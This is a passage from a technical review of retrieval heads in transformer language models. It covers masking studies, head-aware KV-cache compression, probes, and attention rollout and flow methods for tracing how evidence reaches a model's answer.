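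Wu and colleagues ran 600 tests on each model, combining three needles with 20 text lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and 10 insertion depths. They classed a head as a retrieval head if its average score across the tests exceeded 0.1. Across four model families, 45% to 73% of heads scored exactly zero, and about 3% to 6% passed the threshold. That is about 30 to 60 heads in a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama-2 7B.

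Further training seems to leave these heads in place. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between the head scores of Llama-2 7B and those of a variant trained for contexts of 80,000 tokens. Correlations between model families are close to zero, which is unsurprising because there is no reason to expect the fifth head of one model's tenth layer to resemble the head at the same position in another model.

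The number of retrieval heads may be more stable than their share of all heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models that have the same number of attention parameters but divide them into either fewer, wider heads or more, narrower ones. The models with wider heads have a higher share of retrieval heads but a similar number of them. The number, rather than the share, sets $k$ in the earlier bound on spare routes.

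### What happens without them

To test whether models depend on retrieval heads, Wu and colleagues masked (disabled) them in order of retrieval score, highest first, on a new set of needle tests. With the top 20 masked, the 80,000-token variant of Llama-2 7B scored 63.6, against 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. With about 50 masked, roughly 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 (the published plot covers three), while masking random heads lowered scores much less.

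Masking only some of the retrieval heads often led to partial answers, which might include the sandwich but omit Dolores Park. Answers typically became incomplete once Wu and colleagues had masked the heads with scores above 0.4, and masking more heads led to more invented answers, such as a recommendation of the Golden Gate Bridge. In the 80,000-token Llama variant, 12 heads retrieved at least one token in every test, while weaker heads responded only to certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park", so a head left unmasked may carry only part of a fact.

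Masking retrieval heads also lowers performance on tasks without planted sentences. On questions about recent news articles, Mistral 7B had an F1 score of 55.7 with all its heads, 47.5 with its top 50 retrieval heads masked, and 32.3 with its top 100 masked. Masking 100 random heads instead gave a score of 55.4.

Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are less clear. When the model reasoned step by step, masking 100 retrieval heads cut its accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%, but masking 100 random heads cut it to 21.3%, which means many other heads mattered too. When the model had to answer at once, masking made little difference. Wu and colleagues explain this by the model's reliance on knowledge from training, but its accuracy on GSM8K was only about 2.5% before masking, so it could hardly fall further.

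*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports larger effects in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both text and images. Masking the heads detected in 8,000-token prompts reduced retrieval to 9.1% for text and zero for images in prompts of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens. Masking heads detected in 128,000-token prompts reduced both to zero in prompts of 8,000 to 35,000 tokens. Retrieval in this model thus appears to depend on many of the same heads at very different prompt lengths.

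Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, report that Llama-3.1 8B has 40 retrieval heads at the 0.1 threshold. Those 40 query heads read from at most 40 of the model's 256 KV heads. Eviction could therefore make a token unavailable to every retrieval head while keeping 216 of its 256 entries, and the GER counted across the whole model would still be zero.

However, masking a head is more disruptive than evicting one fact, because it removes everything the head contributes, including what has nothing to do with the needle. The comparison with random heads controls for this only if retrieval heads contribute about as much to other computations as the average head does, and none of these studies has shown that.

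### The active heads change from token to token

A head that retrieves a little all the time can have the same average score over 600 tests as one that is indispensable for a few tokens. Lin, Li and colleagues (*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, 2026) therefore gave each head a 1 or a 0 for every token the model wrote, using the retrieval score's two conditions. Their needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random identifier, which could not have been in any model's training data.

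In Llama-3.1 8B, about 13 heads retrieved at each step on average. The active heads changed from step to step, and 238 of the model's 1,024 heads retrieved at some point. The table gives the results for all five models. Its last two columns compare the active heads with a fixed list of the heads with the highest average scores. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

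| Model | Active heads per step | Active at some step | Similarity to top 20 | Similarity to top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Lin and colleagues' measurements imply that a long fixed list contains most of the active heads, although they conclude from the falling similarity that it misses most of them. Jaccard similarity has to fall when the fixed list grows much longer than the set of active heads. If all 13 active heads in Llama-3.1 8B were always among the top 100, the average similarity would be only 12.97/100 = 0.130, and they measured 0.124. The top 100 must therefore contain at least 12.4 of the 13 active heads on average, or 95%. The same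 calculation gives at least 89% for Qwen3 8B and about 99% for the other three models.

So the active heads do change from token to token, but mostly within a fixed set of about a tenth of all heads. A list of 20 heads is too short, because in Llama-3.1 8B it contains at least 7 of the 13 active heads on average, and probably 8 or 9.

Lin and colleagues then masked the active heads. For every token, they ran the model once normally, recorded which heads retrieved, discarded the token and reran the step with those heads masked. This damaged retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed list, and more than masking random heads. In a second experiment, with 5,000-token texts and 20 runs per setting, they limited the number of active heads they masked. Accuracy fell from 1.0 with none masked to 0.0 with 20 masked.

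Once the researchers had masked at least five heads, between 4.5 and 7 other heads from the fixed top 20 started retrieving. These are peak counts, taken from the best single step of each run, because retrieval often collapsed later in the answer. Lin and colleagues infer that the original heads are irreplaceable.

That claim is too strong, because the mask removed heads that a first run had already shown to find the right token. The mask could remove up to 20 heads, and an average of 13 were active, so it usually removed every head that had succeeded. This is good evidence that the model was using those heads for that token. But an eviction method has to act before anyone knows which heads will succeed, so ordinary compression should rarely do damage this precise.

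The scoring may also overstate how complete the collapse was. The model got credit only if it reproduced the identifier exactly. If the identifier takes 20 tokens and the remaining heads recover each with probability 0.9, the model gets all of them right only 12% of the time. At 0.8 it does so about 1% of the time, so 20 runs would probably produce no successes. A fairer test of whether the heads are irreplaceable would choose them while the model copied one identifier and mask them while it copied another.

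The number of active heads is a more realistic $k$ for the earlier bound. With 13 separate caches, each keeping the token with probability 0.1 as before, the bound is $1 - 0.9^{13} \approx 0.75$. For a code of four tokens, the chance that every token survives in at least one of these caches is about 0.31. Both figures assume that one head is enough, which the partial answers in Wu and colleagues' experiments make doubtful.

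Go and Park found more regularity than Lin and colleagues. They scored each head by the largest weight it gives to any one position in the context, and ranked the heads by this score over the whole answer. The rank correlation with that ranking was 0.58 for scores taken at the last token of the prompt and 0.77 for scores taken at the first token of the answer. In code, where answers begin with formatting, the correlation was only 0.41 at the first token but rose to 0.77 at the first token with real content. This suggests that much of the change in ranking happens between reading the prompt and writing the answer.

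### Retrieval without literal copying

The retrieval score has a blind spot that has nothing to do with timing. If a passage mentions that someone was born in Lyon and the correct answer is "France", no head can earn credit, because the answer doesn't repeat a token from the passage. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measure instead how much attention a head gives to the relevant passages while it reads the question. For a question $q$ and a set of relevant passages $D^*$, the score is

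$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t_q \in q}\;\sum_{d \in D^*}\;\sum_{t_d \in d} A_h(t_q, t_d)$$

where $A_h(t_q, t_d)$ is the weight that the head gives to passage token $t_d$ from question token $t_q$. If a question has four tokens, and a head gives the relevant passage total weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 from them, its score is 0.4. The calculation needs no answer at all, only someone's judgement of which passages are relevant.

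Zhang and colleagues used 70 examples from a test of long-term memory in chat assistants to rank attention heads. In Llama-3.1 8B, masking the top 32 heads by this measure made the model fail almost completely on needle tests. Masking the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' measure hurt performance much less, even though that measure is derived from needle tests. The two lists share 8 heads, compared with 1 expected by chance, so they are related but not the same.

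One possible explanation is that the lists capture different stages of a route. The copying score counts only reads made while the model generates text. Heads that attend from the question to the relevant passage may act earlier, moving information about the passage onto the question's tokens, where later heads use it to find the answer. Masking the earlier heads would then deprive many copying heads of this information at once. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but it fits Go and Park's finding that different heads matter most during prefill and decoding.

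They also used the heads for search, ranking passages by the attention each received. When only 16 selected heads in Llama-3.1 8B did the scoring, the ten top-ranked passages included 91.8% of the relevant material in the memory test, against 85.3% for a comparable method that uses all heads. Most heads apparently add more noise than signal to the ranking.

### Training a model through its retrieval heads

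If retrieval heads limit how well a model uses long texts, strengthening them should help. Ma and Okazaki tried this. They had a model answer ordinary chat requests, which averaged only 64 tokens, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked. They then trained it to prefer the intact model's answers.

Training raised the average score of Llama-3.1 8B from 46.40 to 48.68 on a collection of long-context tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens. When the worse answers used in training were produced by masking the same number of non-retrieval heads instead, the score rose to 47.19, so about two thirds of the gain depended on choosing retrieval heads. The largest relative gains were on tasks that require tracking sources. For example, the score for answers with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25. After training, the retrieval scores of the 40 masked heads had risen by an average of 0.051, while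 those of the other heads had barely changed.

Qwen3 8B improved less, from 44.73 to 45.62, and at this length masking random heads worked slightly better, at 45.86. Ma and Okazaki's explanation is that a few heads have high retrieval scores in Llama-3.1, whereas in Qwen3 the ability is spread over more heads, which can make up for the masked ones. That is plausible, but they compared only four models, and the scores of one aren't directly comparable because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The number of heads counted as retrieval heads also depends partly on the chosen threshold, and after trying different values they used 0.05 instead of 0.1 for every model except Llama-3.1.

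### Giving some heads more cache

Compression experiments offer a more direct test of whether routes are equal, because they remove tokens and leave the heads running. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Heads Matter*, introduced HeadKV, which divides a fixed number of cache entries among heads according to their importance. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads and an average budget of $b$ entries per head, head $h$ receives

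$$b_h = \left(b - \frac{b}{\beta}\right) + S_h \cdot \frac{b}{\beta} \cdot L H$$

Here $S_h$ is the head's share of total importance, and $\beta$ sets how much of the budget goes into a common pool. With 1,024 heads, $b = 128$ and $\beta = 2$, every head keeps 64 entries and the remaining 65,536 go into the pool. A head with no measured importance stays at 64, while a head with 2% of the total importance gets 1,375 in total.

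Fu, Cai and colleagues tried two measures of importance. One was Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, which is zero for nearly 70% of heads. The other uses questions that need some reasoning, such as what the younger of two people likes to do. It counts all the attention a head gives to the correct answer, even where another token has the highest weight. The table shows average scores on six question-answering datasets when the cache keeps 128 entries per head, about 1.5% of its full size. SnapKV gives every head the same budget, and HeadKV uses SnapKV's rule to choose tokens within each head.

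| Method | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SnapKV, equal budgets | 26.43 | 26.65 |
| HeadKV, retrieval score | 30.38 | 31.01 |
| HeadKV, retrieval and reasoning score | 32.00 | 31.41 |
| Full cache | 32.90 | 32.98 |

With the same total memory and the same rule for choosing tokens, giving retrieval heads more entries recovered well over half of the score lost to compression. The reported scores use the best of eight values of $\beta$, which raises HeadKV's results a little, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. Most of the gain came simply from giving heads unequal budgets, and on Mistral the new measure of importance added only 0.4 points.

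Tang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *RazorAttention*, sharpened the contrast by keeping the full cache in some heads and only recent text in the rest. To choose the heads, they fed a model random tokens repeated four times and looked for induction heads and echo heads, which attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. They kept the full cache in the top 14% of heads by induction score and the top 1% by echo score.

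In one experiment on Qwen1.5 7B, the unprotected heads kept only the latest 4,000 tokens. Averaged over three question-answering datasets, the scores were:

| Heads with the full cache | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 44.8 |
| 15%, retrieval heads | 44.4 |
| 15%, random heads | 37.6 |
| None | 37.0 |

The random heads are the most informative case. Every distant token still had a copy in 15% of the model's heads, so GER, counted over the whole model, was zero. Yet the model did barely better than with no distant copies. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the one-surviving-route view, in which a copy in any head is enough. Its defenders can reply that a copy creates no route if the head holding it never attends to it, and their definition allows for this when the threshold is above zero. But then the number of surviving copies is of little use without knowing which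 heads hold them.

The set that needs protection isn't always so small. On needle tests with the chat version of Qwen1.5 7B, protecting 5% of heads as induction heads gave a score of 69.5%, 8% gave 78.4% and 14% gave 86.6%, close to the 87.1% of the full cache. Each setting also protected 1% of heads as echo heads. For texts of a million tokens, Tang and colleagues protected 30% of heads. They also had to replace the discarded tokens in every other head with a single averaged key and value, because needle scores fell clearly without it. So the unprotected heads must contribute something from distant text, even if only a rough summary.

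Grouped-query attention also increases the memory needed for protection. Tang and colleagues keep the full cache of a KV head if any of the query heads that share it qualifies. If four query heads share each KV head and a randomly scattered 15% of query heads qualify, 48% of KV heads need a full cache.

Engineers have kept building on the idea. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes distinguishing retrieval heads from "streaming" heads, which attend to nearby text, as a practical way to save memory. The method in *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) keeps the full cache only for retrieval heads and discards distant tokens for the other heads.

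Go and Park's method, PeekKV, chooses heads for each prompt instead of using a fixed list. It lets the model generate up to the first token with real content, checks which heads attend strongly to a single position in the context, and divides the cache among the heads on that basis. On Llama-3.1 8B with 10% of the cache, it scored 89.9 on RULER, against 80.6 for HeadKV and 93.9 for the full cache. Choosing the tokens from prefill attention instead lowered the score only to 89.3, but choosing the heads that way as well lowered it to 78.7. On this benchmark, which consists largely of retrieval, choosing the right heads mattered far more than choosing the right tokens within them.

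The pattern is weaker on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the same two changes lowered the score by 5.5 and 4.3 points, so the choice of tokens mattered at least as much. In the hardest of Go and Park's tool-calling tests, where the model must pick the right function from several, accuracy fell from 67% with the full cache to 43% with HeadKV and 40% with PeekKV, even though both methods kept a fifth of the cache.

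## The view that surviving tokens can still go unused

A model can fail to use evidence that every head can still access. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models prompts that set KEY1 to "apple", later set KEY2 to "banana", and finally asked for KEY1. They deleted nothing from the cache, but with 256 tokens of filler in each gap, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in only 20% of trials.

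In 64% of the errors, the model gave a wrong word from a set of about 50 possible answers. For these cases, Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier for reading one piece of information from a model's internal vectors. The probe had to identify the correct word from the residual stream at the position where the model writes its answer. Random guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

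| Task | Filler per gap | Model's accuracy | Probe, middle layer | Probe, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of two keys | 256 tokens | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| First of two keys | 512 tokens | 0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| First of three values of one key | 256 tokens | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| First of three values of one key | 512 tokens | 0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

At the shorter distance in the two-key task, at least one route had delivered the correct word to the answer position in most of these errors. The word seems to have arrived in the second half of the network, because the probe found little at the middle layer. At 512 tokens the probe recovered much less, so in some of those errors the model may simply have failed to fetch the word.

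The 74% is hard to interpret because the probe may succeed by elimination. If the vector contains both "apple" and "banana" and the model is about to write "banana", the right answer must be "apple". The vector could contain both words without any information linking "apple" to KEY1. The model would still be failing to use available evidence, but the failure would begin before the final choice between words, where Karim and colleagues locate it.

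They also patched activations from successful runs, which had random filler, into failing runs, which had filler full of decoys. In three model families, late attention layers restored the correct answer while late feed-forward layers worked against it. The token-attention graph leaves out feed-forward layers, so it would show an intact route in such a case.

Other papers report similar gaps. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) describes models that answer incorrectly even though their internal vectors reveal where the important passage is. *MMLongCite* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for text and images, attended strongly to the evidence but cited it poorly, its correctness score was only 38.89. On the same benchmark's search task, Gemini 3 Pro did almost equally well wherever the evidence was placed, so transformers don't all have this weakness to the same degree.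 However, *Mixing Matters* (2026) still finds that accuracy varies with the position of the evidence, although its data on the internal cause are only correlational.

### Representational rigidity

These failures did not require compression, but Ananthanarayanan and colleagues propose that compression can also cause them through what they call representational rigidity. In their account, many heads in a layer concentrate on the same token, and when compression changes what they can read, they do not shift their attention to the evidence that survives. The idea is meant to explain the wrong answers at a low GER, when few answer tokens had disappeared from every head.

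To measure the concentration, they take the token $t^*_{\ell,h}$ to which head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives its highest weight, count the distinct tokens among these, and divide by the number of heads:

$$\text{Consensus}(\ell) = \frac{\left|\{t^*_{\ell,h} : h \in H\}\right|}{|H|}$$

The name is confusing, because a low score means strong agreement. Their third proposition uses a different quantity, the largest share of heads that favour any one token:

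$$\rho_\ell = \max_t \frac{\left|\{h : t^*_{\ell,h} = t\}\right|}{|H|}$$

Here are three possible layers of eight heads each, reading the prompt about the code.

| Where the heads' highest weights fall | Distinct tokens | Consensus | $\rho_\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on the first token, 1 on "code", 1 on "4729" | 3 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 3 on the first token, 3 on "code", 2 on "4729" | 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
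| 8 on eight different tokens | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |

The first two layers have the same consensus score, although twice as many heads attend most to the same token in the first layer as in the second. Consensus is therefore a rather loose proxy for the quantity in the proposition.

Proposition 3 covers the case where compression deletes the token that the most heads in a layer weight highest, and removes it from those heads. At least a fraction $\rho_\ell$ of the heads must then give their highest weight to another token. If these new top tokens systematically exclude the answer tokens, the "effective probability" of reaching the evidence in that layer falls by a factor proportional to $\rho_\ell$.

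The first part is true by definition, but the second assumes most of what it needs to show, that the heads won't attend to the evidence. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues give no proof and don't define the effective probability. Rescaling the remaining weights would instead increase attention to the evidence. If a head gives 0.60 to the first token, 0.30 to "code" and 0.10 to "4729", deleting the first token leaves "code" with the largest weight but also raises the weight on "4729" to 0.25. And if the token with the most weight is itself the evidence, deleting it simply erases the evidence.

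A better argument for harm involves attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. The first token of the prompt is usually one. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found that sinks have value vectors with much smaller norms than other tokens, so a head that attends mostly to a sink writes little into the residual stream. If compression deletes the sink, all the head's weight falls on tokens with ordinary values, and it writes much more. Six heads doing this at once might obscure the signal from "4729". But the heads would still have as much access to the evidence as before, so the problem would be noise.

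The experiment may also rarely delete a popular token. Devoto and colleagues score a token's importance by adding a small constant, usually 0.02, to its expected attention weight, then multiplying the sum by the length of its value vector. A token with an expected weight of 0.6 gets a sum of 0.62, while an average token in a 1,000-token passage gets 0.021. The popular token would score higher unless its value vector were about 30 times shorter than the average token's.

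### What the heads in Llama and Qwen agree on

The two model families in the experiment had contrasting patterns. In Llama, heads agreed in the early layers and spread out over more tokens later. In Qwen, they were diverse early and converged in the last layers, like a funnel. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues suggest that the two families settle what matters at different depths, and that rigidity is most plausible where heads converge late, as in Qwen. (The appendix describes Qwen's consensus scores as increasing, which by the published definition would mean growing diversity, so the plotted score may be reversed.)

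The accuracy results don't show Qwen coping worse with compression while its evidence survives, which we would expect if late convergence made a model rigid. Qwen 2.5 7B lost accuracy more gradually than Llama-3 8B on knowledge manipulation, and hallucination rose sharply near 90% compression in both families. The 3B Qwen model sometimes didn't converge, yet it failed at about the same point as the others.

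The agreement may also have little to do with the passage. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) classes about 46% of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B as strong sinks for the first token, using an attention threshold of 0.8. A head that gives the first token more than 0.8 of its attention must attend to that token most, so all such heads count as agreeing.

The depth at which sinks form may also explain the contrast between the families. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), attention to the first token in Llama-2-7B starts low and jumps at about layer 2. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds that the sink in Qwen3-4B becomes prominent only after layer 7. The early agreement in Llama could simply be its sink appearing early.

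Wong and colleagues searched 11 model families for secondary sinks, which form in the middle layers and last for 2 to 22 layers. They found them in Qwen2.5 and five related families, but not in Llama-3.1. These sinks appear around the layers where the first token draws the least attention. Heads in Qwen's middle layers might therefore divide their attention among several meaningless tokens and return to the first token later, which would look like late convergence.

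This explanation is also untested. The sink studies mostly used other versions of the models, and Wong and colleagues looked at long reasoning traces, but the compression experiment used short passages. Recomputing consensus without the first token and any other sinks would show whether the heads agree on anything that matters for the answer.

Even then, the link between consensus and errors would only be a correlation, because Ananthanarayanan and colleagues did not change how much the heads agreed while keeping the surviving tokens fixed. Wang and colleagues did control which KV heads kept a planted fact, and only three of the eight in Qwen3-4B gave the model a usable trace of it on their own. This is direct evidence that a surviving copy can be useless, but the experiment did not test consensus.

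### Probes that predict a category

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues' other evidence comes from probes. They ran each example through a compressed model, combined the model's hidden states from several layers into one vector, and trained a linear probe to predict from it whether the correct answer was a person, thing, organisation, creature, location, number, date or event.

Some categories remained easy to read near 90% compression, even as hallucination rose sharply. Others, especially organisations and creatures, became unreadable at much lower compression, and creatures were hard to identify even without compression. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues conclude that information can survive in the model without influencing what it writes.

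The probes don't establish this, because they predict only the answer's category. For the question "In which city are the Stones of Pharaohs located?", a probe could predict "location" from the word "city" alone, and the pipeline never prunes the question. Such a probe would do equally well if every token of the passage had been pruned. Identifying one of eight equally likely categories takes 3 bits of information, while identifying a four-digit code takes about 13.3. A model that has lost the code "4729" may still represent that the answer should be a number, and then make one up.

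Running the same probe on the questions without the passages would show how much of its score came from the questions' wording. A better probe would have to identify the answer itself, as in Karim and colleagues' experiment.

The opposite mismatch sometimes occurred too, with probe scores falling early while the model continued to answer correctly. In those cases, the model must have been relying on information that the probe didn't detect. Neither mismatch provides much evidence about rigidity.

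### A drop that pruning cannot explain

One result looks like strong evidence that surviving text can go unused. On the coreference task, accuracy was much lower when the pruning method received the candidate questions in advance. Llama-3 8B scored 75.63 without the questions and 60.90 with them, and Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 78.89 to 52.00. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues suggest that pruning with the questions makes a model commit too early and so fail to abstain when the passage contains an inconsistency.

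But these scores come from a table for 0% compression. Nothing had yet disappeared from the cache, so pruning can't have caused the difference.

The prompt did differ, because the question-aware condition puts a list of candidate questions before the passage. Coreference passages average 44 tokens and have nine questions each, so even at six tokens per question the list would be longer than the passage. It could easily distract the model or lead it to answer when it should abstain. The effect is specific to this task, since Qwen's scores on the other six tasks changed by less than two points.

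So the model may well be failing to use text it has access to, but the drop is a prompting effect. Subtracting the gap at 0% compression from the gap at each higher level would show whether question-aware pruning adds to it.

### Competition from the model's own text

Studies of summarisation provide better evidence because researchers have intervened on what the heads read. Fu and colleagues found that unsupported statements become more common as a summary goes on. This happened in every model they examined, even when the full cache kept the entire source available.

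Compression adds to the problem, as the SnapKV scores for Llama-3-8B showed. Fu and colleagues put the score with 64 cache entries per head at 3.36 times the full-cache level, but their data imply it was probably 4.36 times that level. The figure behind their claim gives 335.9%, 277.5%, 222.3% and 91.8% for the four cache sizes, from smallest to largest. If these percentages are increases, all four SnapKV scores imply the same full-cache score, about 19.06, whereas treating them as multiples gives full-cache scores ranging from about 25 to 40.

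To see where the heads were looking, they used the lookback ratio, the share of a head's attention that goes to the source instead of the text generated so far:

$$LR_{\ell,h,t} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{source}} \alpha_{\ell,h,t,i}}{\sum_{i \in \text{source}} \alpha_{\ell,h,t,i} + \sum_{i \in \text{generated}} \alpha_{\ell,h,t,i}}$$

With a full cache, the top retrieval heads kept a high ratio throughout the summary, but with a small cache their ratio fell sharply as the model wrote. Fu and colleagues interpret this drop as the heads losing their ability to stay focused on the source.

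Part of that fall would occur even if the head's behaviour didn't change, because the model's own text makes up a larger share of the entries when fewer source entries remain. After the model has written 300 tokens, a head that gives every entry the same weight has a ratio of 1,024/1,324, or 0.77, with 1,024 source entries. With 64, the ratio is 64/364, or 0.18.

*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ratio and avoided this by comparing the average attention weight per source token with the average per generated token. Its version would be 0.5 in both cases. In its experiments, which involved no compression, GPT-4o judged only 49.6% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 1,000 news summaries to be correct, although each article was in the model's context.

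A classifier that received only the heads' lookback ratios could often detect the hallucinated passages. When trained on question answering and tested on summaries, it scored 85.3 on a scale where 50 is chance, slightly better than classifiers that used the model's hidden states. Where heads attend is evidently related to hallucination, but the correlation could arise because the model attends less to the source after it has already made an error.

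Fu and colleagues tested the causal direction by preventing some heads from reading the summary generated so far. Their method, HalluKV, starts from HeadKV's compressed cache and blocks the generated text for the top 20% of heads by retrieval score. The table gives the average hallucination scores for all six models, where lower is better.

| Model | HeadKV | HalluKV | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43.83 | 38.34 | −5.49 |
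| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.12 | 32.37 | −4.75 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 28.46 | 29.13 | +0.67 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 29.49 | 27.95 | −1.54 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.98 | 27.94 | −1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.19 | 28.69 | −0.50 |

Competition for attention could explain the improvement in the Llama models. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the relevant passage, 0.2 to the rest of the source and 0.5 to the model's own summary, blocking the summary doubles what the head writes from the relevant passage.

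The timing also fits. On Llama-3-8B, hallucination fell more in the second half of the summary, when more generated text was competing for attention. With 256 entries per head, it fell by 19% in the first half and 33% in the second.

The improvement may come from the heads putting more weight on the source, but the block also prevents them from copying earlier mistakes, and one unsupported sentence can easily lead to another. An experiment could separate the two effects by removing what the heads read from the generated text while keeping their weights on the source at the original values. If hallucination still fell, copied mistakes would be a large part of the problem.

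It is also unclear how much the benefit depends on retrieval heads. Averaged over cache sizes on Llama-3-8B, blocking the top 5% of heads left hallucination almost unchanged, at 1.01 times its original level. By the usual threshold, that 5% would contain most or all of the model's retrieval heads. Hallucination fell only when more heads were blocked, to 0.87 times its original level at 20% and 0.84 at 30%. Fu and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so blocking 20% of heads chosen by some other rule might have worked as well. Blocking half the heads raised hallucination to 1.44 times its original level, presumably because a model needs to read its own text to continue it sensibly.

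For some models, competition can matter more than cache size. On a summarisation task with longer documents, Mistral-7B v0.3 had a hallucination score of 84.2 using HeadKV with 64 entries per head. Increasing the cache to sixteen times that size lowered the score only to 77.8, while keeping 64 entries but blocking the generated text lowered it to 68.8. For Llama-3.1-8B, the larger cache lowered the score from 75.5 to 65.1, but blocking the generated text at 64 entries raised it slightly, to 76.6.

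## How researchers trace a route, and what each method can prove

The three views rest on different measurements. The reachability graph records where heads attend, the evidence for retrieval heads comes mostly from disabling them, and Karim and colleagues patched activations to learn why a model did not use a word it had already retrieved. These methods can give different answers for the same model and prompt.

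A small network with invented numbers makes the methods easier to compare. Its input is three tokens, "4729", "." and "Answer:". It has two layers with two heads each (1a and 1b, then 2a and 2b) and no feed-forward layers. The example tracks the number signal, the part of the residual stream that represents 4729. This signal starts at 10 units at "4729" and zero at the other two positions. When a head reads from a position, it multiplies the signal there by its attention weight and by a fixed copying strength, then adds the result to the position it is writing to.

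| Head | Reading from | Weight on "4729" | Weight on "." | Weight on "Answer:" | Copying strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | "." | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | 1 |
| 1a | "Answer:" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1b | "." | 0.4 | 0.6 | – | 0 |
| 1b | "Answer:" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2a | "Answer:" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2b | "Answer:" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first position can read only itself, so head 1a doubles the signal there to 20. The head also writes 8 units at the full stop and 2 at "Answer:". After the second layer, the signal at "Answer:" has these parts.

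| Source | Units |
|---|---|
| Already there after layer 1 | 2.00 |
| Head 2a reading "." | 6.40 |
| Head 2a reading "4729" | 2.00 |
| Head 2b reading "4729" | 1.40 |
| Three smaller reads | 0.38 |
| Total | 12.18 |

Including one of the smaller reads, 54% of the signal arrives through the full stop.

### Graphs of attention weights

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to combine attention weights across layers. Attention rollout treats each weight as the share of information that passes along a connection. It multiplies the weights along a path and adds up all the paths, which amounts to multiplying the layers' attention matrices. Abnar and Zuidema average the heads in each layer and allow for the residual stream by mixing in an equal part of the identity matrix, so $A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$. In the example,

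$$(0.2,\; 0.25,\; 0.55)\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.3&0.7&0\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix} = (0.33,\; 0.23,\; 0.44)$$

The row on the left holds the second-layer weights for "Answer:", and the matrix holds the first-layer weights for all three positions. Rollout therefore gives "4729" a share of 0.33 in the final vector at "Answer:": 0.200 from reading it directly in layer 2, 0.075 through the full stop, and 0.055 that was already at "Answer:" after layer 1. This makes the direct read the main route, with 61% of the total, but it actually delivers 28% of the number signal. Rollout gets the order wrong because it averages the heads as if they all copied equally well.

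Attention flow treats each attention weight as the capacity of a connection and computes the most that could flow from one position to another. A path can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows. For "4729" the three paths allow 0.2, 0.25 and 0.1. With two layers, no two of these paths share a connection, so the maximum flow is their sum, 0.55. In deeper networks paths do share connections, and an algorithm has to divide the shared capacity among them.

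Rollout and flow both did well on the task Abnar and Zuidema designed for them. The researchers trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then measured how much the prediction changed when they blanked out each word. At the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, compared with 0.29 for raw attention weights. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with gradients instead, all three correlations were below 0.15.

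These models could attend in both directions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models that attend only backwards, rollout and flow will favour early tokens. In the example, if every head spread its attention evenly over the tokens it could see, rollout would still give (0.32, 0.24, 0.44), almost the same as before. The apparent preference for "4729" over the full stop therefore comes almost entirely from token order. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "information flow" only for what the rollout calculation encodes, which may differ from how a model's hidden states develop.

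In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) keep maximum flow but offer other capacities. One is the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much the output would change if the weight changed slightly. Another is the weight multiplied by this gradient. In the second layer of the example, this product equals the number of units each read delivers, so it corrects the main fault of using weights alone.

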